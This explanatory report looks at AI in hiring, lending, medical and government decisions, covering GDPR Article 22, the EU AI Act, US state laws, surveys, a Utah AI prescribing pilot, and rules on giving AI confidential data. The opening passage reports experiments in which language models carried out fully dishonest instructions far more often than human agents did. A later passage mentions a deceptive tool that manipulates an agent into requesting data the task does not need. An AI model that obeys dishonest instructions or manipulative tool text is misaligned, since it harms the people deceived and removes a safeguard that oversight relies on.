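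About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Most stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, but only 12% to 16% did when they just set a goal, which let them get the machine to lie without telling it to. Similarly, a manager could ask a screening tool for "people who will stay for years", and it might reject women who might have children without being told to.

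The experiments measured cheating, not how responsible people felt. A weaker sense of responsibility is a plausible explanation, but some participants may have seen the goal setting as part of the game rather than as a lie. The problem is also not entirely specific to AI, since participants who gave instructions in ordinary language did not always ask a language model to cheat more than they asked a human agent. But the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. A clerk whose boss tells her to throw out older applicants' CVs might refuse or report it, and delegating to AI can remove that safeguard.

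### What Article 22 gives a rejected applicant

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, which in practice works as a general ban. The law lists the exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chambers of labour.

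An employer that uses either of those exceptions must let Maria ask for a person to step in, give her side and contest the decision. It must also tell her that it makes decisions this way and give her meaningful information about the logic. These are strong rights, and they would probably be enough in her case, because anyone who read her CV alongside her objection would find the second job.

But the company can answer that its officer made the decision. European data protection authorities don't count a token gesture as human involvement, and they expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. A six-second review of each file hardly meets that standard. Maria doesn't know how short the review was, though, and the company holds the records that would prove it.

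The word "solely" therefore gives companies a reason to add a human signature. A company that openly lets AI decide owes applicants a human review on request. If it has an officer sign every decision, it can claim that it owes them nothing under Article 22, even though the experiments on checking AI suggest that the officer may accept most of the AI's mistakes.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Member states seemed unconvinced, as an early draft of their compromise kept the structure of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

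The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own. For now, Article 22 applies in its original form.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment, education, law enforcement, access to essential services and the courts. The Act's duties would cover Maria's case even with an officer involved in the decision.

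- The vendor must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay alert to over-relying on it, and disregard its output or stop it.
- The employer must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, a duty that Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out.
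- The employer must inform workers before it uses such a system on them, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, and must tell people when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them.
- Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The explanation would help Maria most, because an employer that had to give her "three years' experience" as a reason would reveal the mistake at once. Her right to an explanation doesn't depend on AI deciding alone, so the officer's signature would not remove it. But Article 86 does not oblige the company to reconsider.

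Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for employment and the other uses above now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

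The right to an explanation was not postponed, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Maria's lawyer could argue that the list of high-risk uses already exists and plainly includes hiring, while the employer's lawyer could argue that no system is high-risk yet.

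Employers also benefit from a provision on older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the new date, the Act applies to its makers and users only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this covers every hiring tool in use today, and it could exempt employers from the duty to explain as well as from human oversight. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private company could keep using an old tool indefinitely without complying.

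This exemption may matter less for generative AI than for older scoring systems. A vendor that replaces the language model inside its tool has arguably changed the design significantly, and vendors have good reason to do that every year or so. Regulators and courts have not settled how large a change must be to count as significant.

The amendment did tighten one rule, which requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to give its maker the information it needs. They can now be fined if they don't. That might help investigators trace Maria's rejection to its source, though she would not receive the fine.

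### American states

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, so Maria's rights there would depend on which state she lived in. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, which larger businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A decision counts as human only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. These conditions make it harder for a company to avoid the rules by having an officer sign everything.

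Californian businesses must tell people before using such technology, explain on request how it reached its result, and let them opt out. A business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it can refuse the opt-out without offering an appeal, provided that it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Maria could argue that the tool doesn't work for that purpose because it lost three years of her experience.

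Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell people when they use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and they must not use it in ways that discriminate. The state's definition of AI explicitly includes generative AI. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and ten business days' notice to candidates. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included an appeal to a person, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

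| Rule | Applies | Notice | Explanation | Human review and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if no person really decides | Now | Yes | The logic involved | Yes, on request |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly from December 2027 | Yes | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | A person oversees the system, but she can't demand a review |
| California | From January 2027 | Yes, before use | Yes, on request | Opt-out or appeal, with an exception for hiring |
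| Illinois | Now | Yes | No | No |
| New York City | Now | Yes | No | No |

### What people ask for

Every rule in the table requires notice, which most Americans say they want. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, 76% wanted companies to disclose when it makes decisions about customers, and 77% wanted schools to disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. Opinion on AI is rarely this one-sided, though disclosure is easy to support because respondents give up nothing for it. By comparison, 59% supported strict regulation of AI and 25% preferred minimal regulation.

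Pew Research Center asked about particular medical tasks in June 2026 and published the answers in August.

| If a provider uses AI to… | Should tell the patient | No need to |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% |

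More people want to know when AI affects a medical judgement than when it only books the appointment, but most want to know in both cases. Article 22 and the California rules apply only to decisions in which a person plays little or no part, so neither covers a doctor who uses AI to take notes and then makes her own diagnosis. The questions in both surveys were about AI in general, so the results can't show whether people would want to hear more, or less, about a chatbot than about a program that reads scans.

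Telling patients that AI is used in their care does not by itself give them more say over it. In Pew's survey, three times as many people wanted more say as were comfortable with what they had. Notice may not tell them much either, since only 22% of those who knew that a provider had used AI said they understood very or extremely well how it was used. Neither survey asked people to choose between notice, an explanation and an appeal. An applicant in Maria's position might gladly give up the notice to have somebody read her CV again.

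### What people fear when government delegates

An experiment in the UK comes closer to measuring what people think they lose. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recruited 1,201 people through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one about processing taxes, one about approving welfare benefits and one about assessing risk in bail decisions. For each, chance determined which of five versions they saw:

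1. Officials do the work, as they do now.
2. AI does it, with benefits such as greater efficiency.
3. AI does it with the same benefits, but government comes to depend on it and loses the human skill to take the work back.
4. AI does it with the same benefits, but people can't fully contest its decisions.
5. AI does it with the same benefits, but nobody can see clearly how it decides.

After each description, participants used seven-point scales to rate their trust in government and their sense that the country is losing control over important decisions. The descriptions covered AI systems in general, although Wuttke and colleagues saw generative AI and agents as the next step.

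The purely favourable version raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36. Mentioning any one of the three risks had a much larger effect. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to 5.36 when people read that they couldn't fully contest decisions, and to 5.43 for each of the other two risks. Trust fell below its level in the version with officials, despite the benefits. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted government to use less AI. The results were similar for tax, welfare and bail.

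Wuttke and colleagues describe a "failure by success", in which efficient AI first wins trust, governments use more of it, and people then notice what they can no longer understand, reverse or challenge. They see this as a danger to democratic legitimacy, which rests on trust and control. The experiment can't show this sequence, because everyone read the descriptions within a few minutes.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AI. The version with officials listed neither benefits nor faults, so nobody read about backlogs or about judges who treat similar people very differently. Reading about a benefits office that nobody can reach by phone might also make people feel they have lost control. The trust gained in the favourable version might come from the promise of efficiency, whether AI or officials deliver it.

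The finding on contesting decisions bears most directly on the law. In a pilot with 301 people, those who read that version were clearly less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state, by 0.90 points. A right of appeal might undo some of the damage. The experiment didn't test one, but a sixth version, in which AI decides and anyone can have an official review the decision, would show how much of the lost control an appeal restores.

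### Handing over in stages

Utah is testing a way to delegate decisions to AI that settles in advance who checks what. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows.

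| Patients | What the physician does | Level of control | Who has considered the patient's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | AI-assisted human decision | The physician, before the treatment |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | AI decision with human oversight | The physician, after the prescription goes out |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | AI-only decision for everyone outside the sample | For most patients, nobody |

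The limits on what the AI can prescribe help justify the scheme. An unsuitable acne cream usually irritates the skin, and the patient can stop using it, so a review that comes a few days late can still help. For a drug that can damage the liver, the middle stage would be much harder to defend.

It is less clear that 500 patients are enough. Suppose the physician finds no serious mistake in the first *n* patients. The highest error rate *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. That rate is about 3% for 100 patients and about 0.6% for 500. If the physician notices only half of the mistakes, the 0.6% becomes 1.2%. A mistake that affects one patient in a thousand would have about a 39% chance of occurring among the first 500.

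Checking weekly samples can reveal more common problems over time, but it does little for individual patients. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, ten of them wrong, and the physician checks 50 at random, each wrong prescription has a one in 20 chance of being checked, and in about 60% of weeks the sample contains none. The chance of finding none over four weeks is about 13%, so the physician would probably learn within a month or two that something was wrong, but most of the patients with the wrong cream would never hear from her.

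Who is responsible depends on whether a physician checked the prescription. If patient 40 has a bad reaction, she can ask the physician why he approved the prescription, and he should be able to explain. If patient 4,000 has one, she can blame only the company that built the system and the state that allowed it, neither of which considered her skin. She would need an easy way to reach a physician afterward. In Europe, her strongest legal rights would begin at about the point where physicians stop checking, because Article 22 applies when no person really takes part in the decision.

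The furniture company could copy the scheme by having an officer read the first 100 applications properly before moving to samples. But rejected applicants usually don't come back, whereas patients tend to return if a cream doesn't work, so the company would have to make sure its samples included rejections. It would also have to give applicants such as Maria the reason along with the polite email, so that they could point out what the tool had missed.

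## Rules on giving AI confidential information

Maria would have done better if the furniture company's tool had read more of her CV, though an applicant who had spent two years in hospital might do better if it read less. Somebody has to give an AI system confidential information before it can use it in a decision, and sharing it creates risks even when the decision is right.

A company that runs an AI system may store the information it receives, train later models on it or share it. Much of that information concerns people who never chose to use AI. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes American lawsuits over programs that record and summarise meetings. One alleges that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations, and another that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. Whether or not these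 allegations are true, any notetaker lets one person in a meeting send everyone else's words to a company the others didn't choose.

The GDPR doesn't stop someone from pasting her sister's messages about a divorce into a chatbot, because it exempts purely personal and household activity, though it does apply to the chatbot's provider.

### A loan decided from income, and one decided from health

Article 9 of both the EU and UK GDPR bans the use of special category data unless one of ten conditions applies. The ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* lists the conditions, which include explicit consent, health care and substantial public interest. Income and debts are not special category data, even if people keep them private.

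Article 22 of the GDPR, in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, limits decisions that no person really takes part in. Under its fourth paragraph, even a decision that fits one of the article's exceptions can't use special category data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force. The Act lifted the general ban for ordinary personal data and kept a ban with exceptions for special category data. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive. The table shows what each system allows when AI alone decides on a loan.

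| What the AI uses | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Income data | Only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents | Allowed on nearly any ordinary legal ground |
| Health data | One of the same exceptions, plus explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or legal power combined with a substantial public interest |
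| What the bank owes the applicant | Notice, and a human review on request | Much the same |

For the loan decided from income, the EU bank has to show that automation is necessary or get the applicant's consent. The British bank can rely on its own legitimate interest in fast decisions, as long as her interests don't outweigh it. (It can't use a newer ground called recognised legitimate interests, which covers purposes such as national security and skips that weighing.)

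The two systems have nearly the same rules for a loan decided from health data. The British consent condition is met only if the applicant has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data the decision is based on. Read literally, it isn't met if she agrees only to the use of her medical letter and the AI also reads her payslips. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), adds that the bank should name the kind of data, ask for this consent separately from any other, and explain the logic and likely consequences of the decision. She must be able to withdraw her consent at any time.

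A British bank that uses the contract route must consider whether it could lend in a less intrusive way, and must also meet one of 23 public interest conditions. Most banks would probably fail the first requirement, because they lend every day without seeing medical records.

The reform made the sensitivity of data matter more in the UK than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". That description fits a loan decision based on income, but automated decisions based on health data are still prohibited, with exceptions.

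These limits on automation don't apply in either place if a bank officer really makes the decision. Article 9 still applies, so the bank would need a condition such as explicit consent before an officer or an AI system read her medical letter. British law now also defines an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and the officer who approved 200 rejections in 20 minutes shouldn't count as meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases meet that test, so a later government could make it harder or easier to meet.

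Generative AI makes income data harder to separate from health data, because the bank statements a language model processes may also show an applicant's payments to a psychotherapist. Under the ICO's draft, inferred health information counts as special category data if the bank intends to infer it or to treat her differently because of it, even if the inference is wrong. A bank could truthfully deny both intentions even if its model had marked her down for the therapy without anyone noticing.

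In the draft's example, an organisation looking for fraud compares so many records that some reveal people's health or trade union membership, and it needs a special category condition for those. This suggests that an organisation may need a condition even for sensitive information it wasn't looking for. The EU's Court of Justice also took a broad view, ruling in 2022 that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. The simplest solution for a bank may be to have ordinary software extract the salary and give the model only that figure.

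Details of the British rules could still change. The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026, and it must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year (*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026).

### Who can release a secret

Doctors, lawyers, employees and officials have duties of secrecy that can forbid disclosure even where data protection law allows it. Who can lift each duty varies.

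The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, lets them assume a patient's consent to sharing information for her own care under four conditions. The sharing must support her care, she must be able to find out how her information is used, she must not have objected, and whoever receives it must understand that it is confidential. Entering her information into a public chatbot whose provider reuses what people type would probably fail the last condition. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations requires organisations to assess the risks to patients' data and safety before using the tools.

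The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a generative AI tool that learns from what users type. A standard sentence in the engagement letter doesn't count. The lawyer has to explain the risks, including that the tool could reveal one client's information to colleagues at the same firm who must not see it.

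Employees' contracts and company policy govern whether they may give confidential information to AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in 2023 against putting sensitive information into public language models. A company that tolerates the practice can also lose legal protection for its trade secrets, since European and American law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

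Canada's guide on generative AI tells federal staff not to enter sensitive or personal information into tools that the government doesn't manage.

A patient or client can therefore refuse herself. But a customer whose complaint an employee pastes into a chatbot, or a citizen whose tax file an official uploads, depends on the organisation to prevent it. She may have data protection rights, but she has no say in the organisation's rules for its staff.

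### Whether a conversation with AI is privileged

Legal privilege can keep a conversation between lawyer and client confidential, even from a court. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that it did not cover a defendant's conversations with a chatbot. He thought he was the first judge in the country to face the question.

Bradley Heppner, an executive, was accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew that prosecutors were investigating him, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence, partly from what his lawyers had told him. The lawyers had not asked him to. When FBI agents searched his home, they found about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and the government asked to read them.

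Privilege covers communications between client and lawyer that are confidential and aim at legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these three elements missing:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a human professional who owes duties and can face discipline.
2. The conversations were not confidential. Claude's users had agreed to a privacy policy under which Anthropic could train on their conversations and disclose them to others, including government regulators.
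3. Heppner did not use Claude to get legal advice from it, since Claude tells users that it can't give any. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner said he meant to discuss the reports with his lawyers.

The reports didn't become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers, and he had waived privilege over anything his lawyers told him that he then typed into Claude. Rakoff also refused to protect the reports as work product, which is material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case.

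Some commentators had compared a chatbot to an online word processor. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. That is true, but people who draft a letter to their lawyer in a word processor don't usually expect to lose privilege because a software company stores the draft. His point about the privacy policy is stronger, but AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* points out that it may not apply to business accounts whose providers promise confidentiality.

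He also left room for lawyers to direct a client's use of AI. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* warns that the lawyer's direction would have to be genuine and documented, so labelling a client's research as lawyer-directed afterwards won't work.

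Other courts have been more protective. AI Law Wiki pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work that a party had prepared with AI. Globes (2026), an Israeli newspaper, reports that a Texas court found privilege covered consulting ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. Until higher courts settle the matter, people in lawsuits would be wise to assume that the other side may read their AI chats. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on a growing number of Americans whose private conversations with chatbots became public that way.

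### What an organisation can choose

Most organisations have to set their own rules within these laws. They have five main options.

| Rule | What it costs | Whose wishes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid AI for all confidential information | The help AI could give | Patients or customers who would rather have a machine read their file than a person |
| Forbid it for certain classes of information | Time spent sorting documents, and mistakes when a harmless one reveals something | Anyone whose worst secret isn't in a listed class |
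| Allow only approved systems | Contracts, security checks and sometimes a weaker tool | The people in the files, who don't choose the system |
| Ask for approval of each disclosure | The approver's time and attention | Everyone in the file except the approver |
| Let the system learn a person's permissions | Wrong predictions, and a record of her choices | Everyone in the file except her, and her too when it guesses wrong |

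A complete ban is the easiest rule to write and perhaps the hardest to enforce. Employees at companies that ban generative AI report more uploads than others do, although the ban may not be the cause. Other rules restrict only certain classes of information, and their effect depends on how broad those classes are. In 2023 the European Commission told its staff never to give online AI tools any information that wasn't already public. That rule is easy to apply but prevents much useful work. A list of forbidden items such as passport numbers would still allow a letter that describes somebody's breakdown without naming the illness.

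With an approved system, an organisation can negotiate what the provider may keep, train on and disclose, which addresses the problem that hurt Heppner. Approved systems do little to prevent misuse inside the organisation. A hospital's own AI system can still show a nurse's medical record to her manager unless the hospital limits who can ask for it.

Asking users for approval works for phone apps because each app needs only a few things, such as the camera or location. Wu and colleagues explain that an AI agent works out what it needs during a task, so nobody can list its requests in advance, and it may make too many for a person to consider each one. A badly or dishonestly written booking tool may also lead the agent to ask for data that the task doesn't require.

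Their alternative, the system that predicts a person's choices, was right 94.4% of the time on the questions it was most confident about, but somebody still has to answer the rest. Wu and colleagues would not give the agent direct access to this system, which should make it harder for a tool that has fooled the agent to get permission as well. The system still learns only what its user is willing to share, which may differ from what her sister would want shared.

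An organisation can combine rules. A clinic could keep all records on an approved system, let the AI use them for treatment without asking the patient, and require her approval before anything goes to her employer or insurer. She would then need to review only the disclosures most likely to harm her.

### Whether consent should decide

Supporters of consent say people should choose whether AI is given their confidential information. noyb (2026), an Austrian privacy group, made this argument in October 2026, when EU member states agreed a position that would let companies develop and run AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Its founder, Max Schrems, called the position "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group objects that it would cover the data of people who were never an AI company's customers, including chats they typed decades ago.

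Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives a milder account, in which companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's, and people could object. noyb answers that those rights would apply anyway, so the text adds no real protection. For special category data, the member states chose a fixed limit instead, allowing it in training material only by accident. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. None of this is law yet, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February.

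Consent also makes sense because people disagree, as Guo's participants did over the same messages. For example, an applicant who missed payments while she had cancer may badly want the bank to know why.

Critics say that relying on consent expects too much of people. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that nobody can manage their data separately with every company that holds it, or foresee what it will reveal once it is combined with other data. The evidence on AI agents supports his argument, because people shared unnecessary data far more often when they wrongly thought the task required it. Heppner's agreement to a privacy policy became a reason to let prosecutors read his conversations. People who need a car loan to get to work also can't easily refuse what the bank asks for.

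The legal scholar Scott Peppet argued in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) that one person's consent, even if free and well informed, can take away other people's choice. Suppose ten loan applicants have health scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the healthiest. The bank offers better terms to healthier applicants. Applicants can prove their scores but don't have to.

1. If nobody reveals a score, the bank treats everyone as average, at 5.5. Applicants with scores of 6 to 10 gain by revealing theirs.
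2. The bank now knows that the silent applicants score between 1 and 5, and treats them as a 3. Those with 4 and 5 reveal their scores.
3. The average of those left falls to 2, so the applicant with 3 speaks up, and then the one with 2.
4. The applicant with a score of 1 never consented to anything, but her silence has told the bank her score.

Not all real applicants would respond this way, and some would stay silent on principle. But the example shows why a right to refuse may give the least protection to people with the most to hide, which is a good argument for fixed limits that no one can waive. The EU's AI Act already sets some. Since February 2025 it has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and systems that use biometric data to deduce traits such as religion or sexual orientation, whether or not the person agrees.

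British law uses both approaches. The ICO's *What are the substantial public interest conditions?* tells organisations to consider explicit consent first, but accepts that there may be good reasons not to offer a choice. For example, someone committing fraud would be unlikely to agree to checks that might expose them.

Consent seems good enough when refusing does little harm and the information concerns only the person asked, as when an assistant checks whether to mention the user's hospital appointment. It is a poor basis for using confidential information to set the price of a loan. But a fixed ban on health data in lending would hurt an applicant who missed payments because she had cancer. The bank could let her explain the missed payments to a loan officer and give the AI system only his conclusion that they shouldn't count against her. It would also have to make sure its model didn't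 penalise applicants who offered no explanation, which outsiders would find hard to check.
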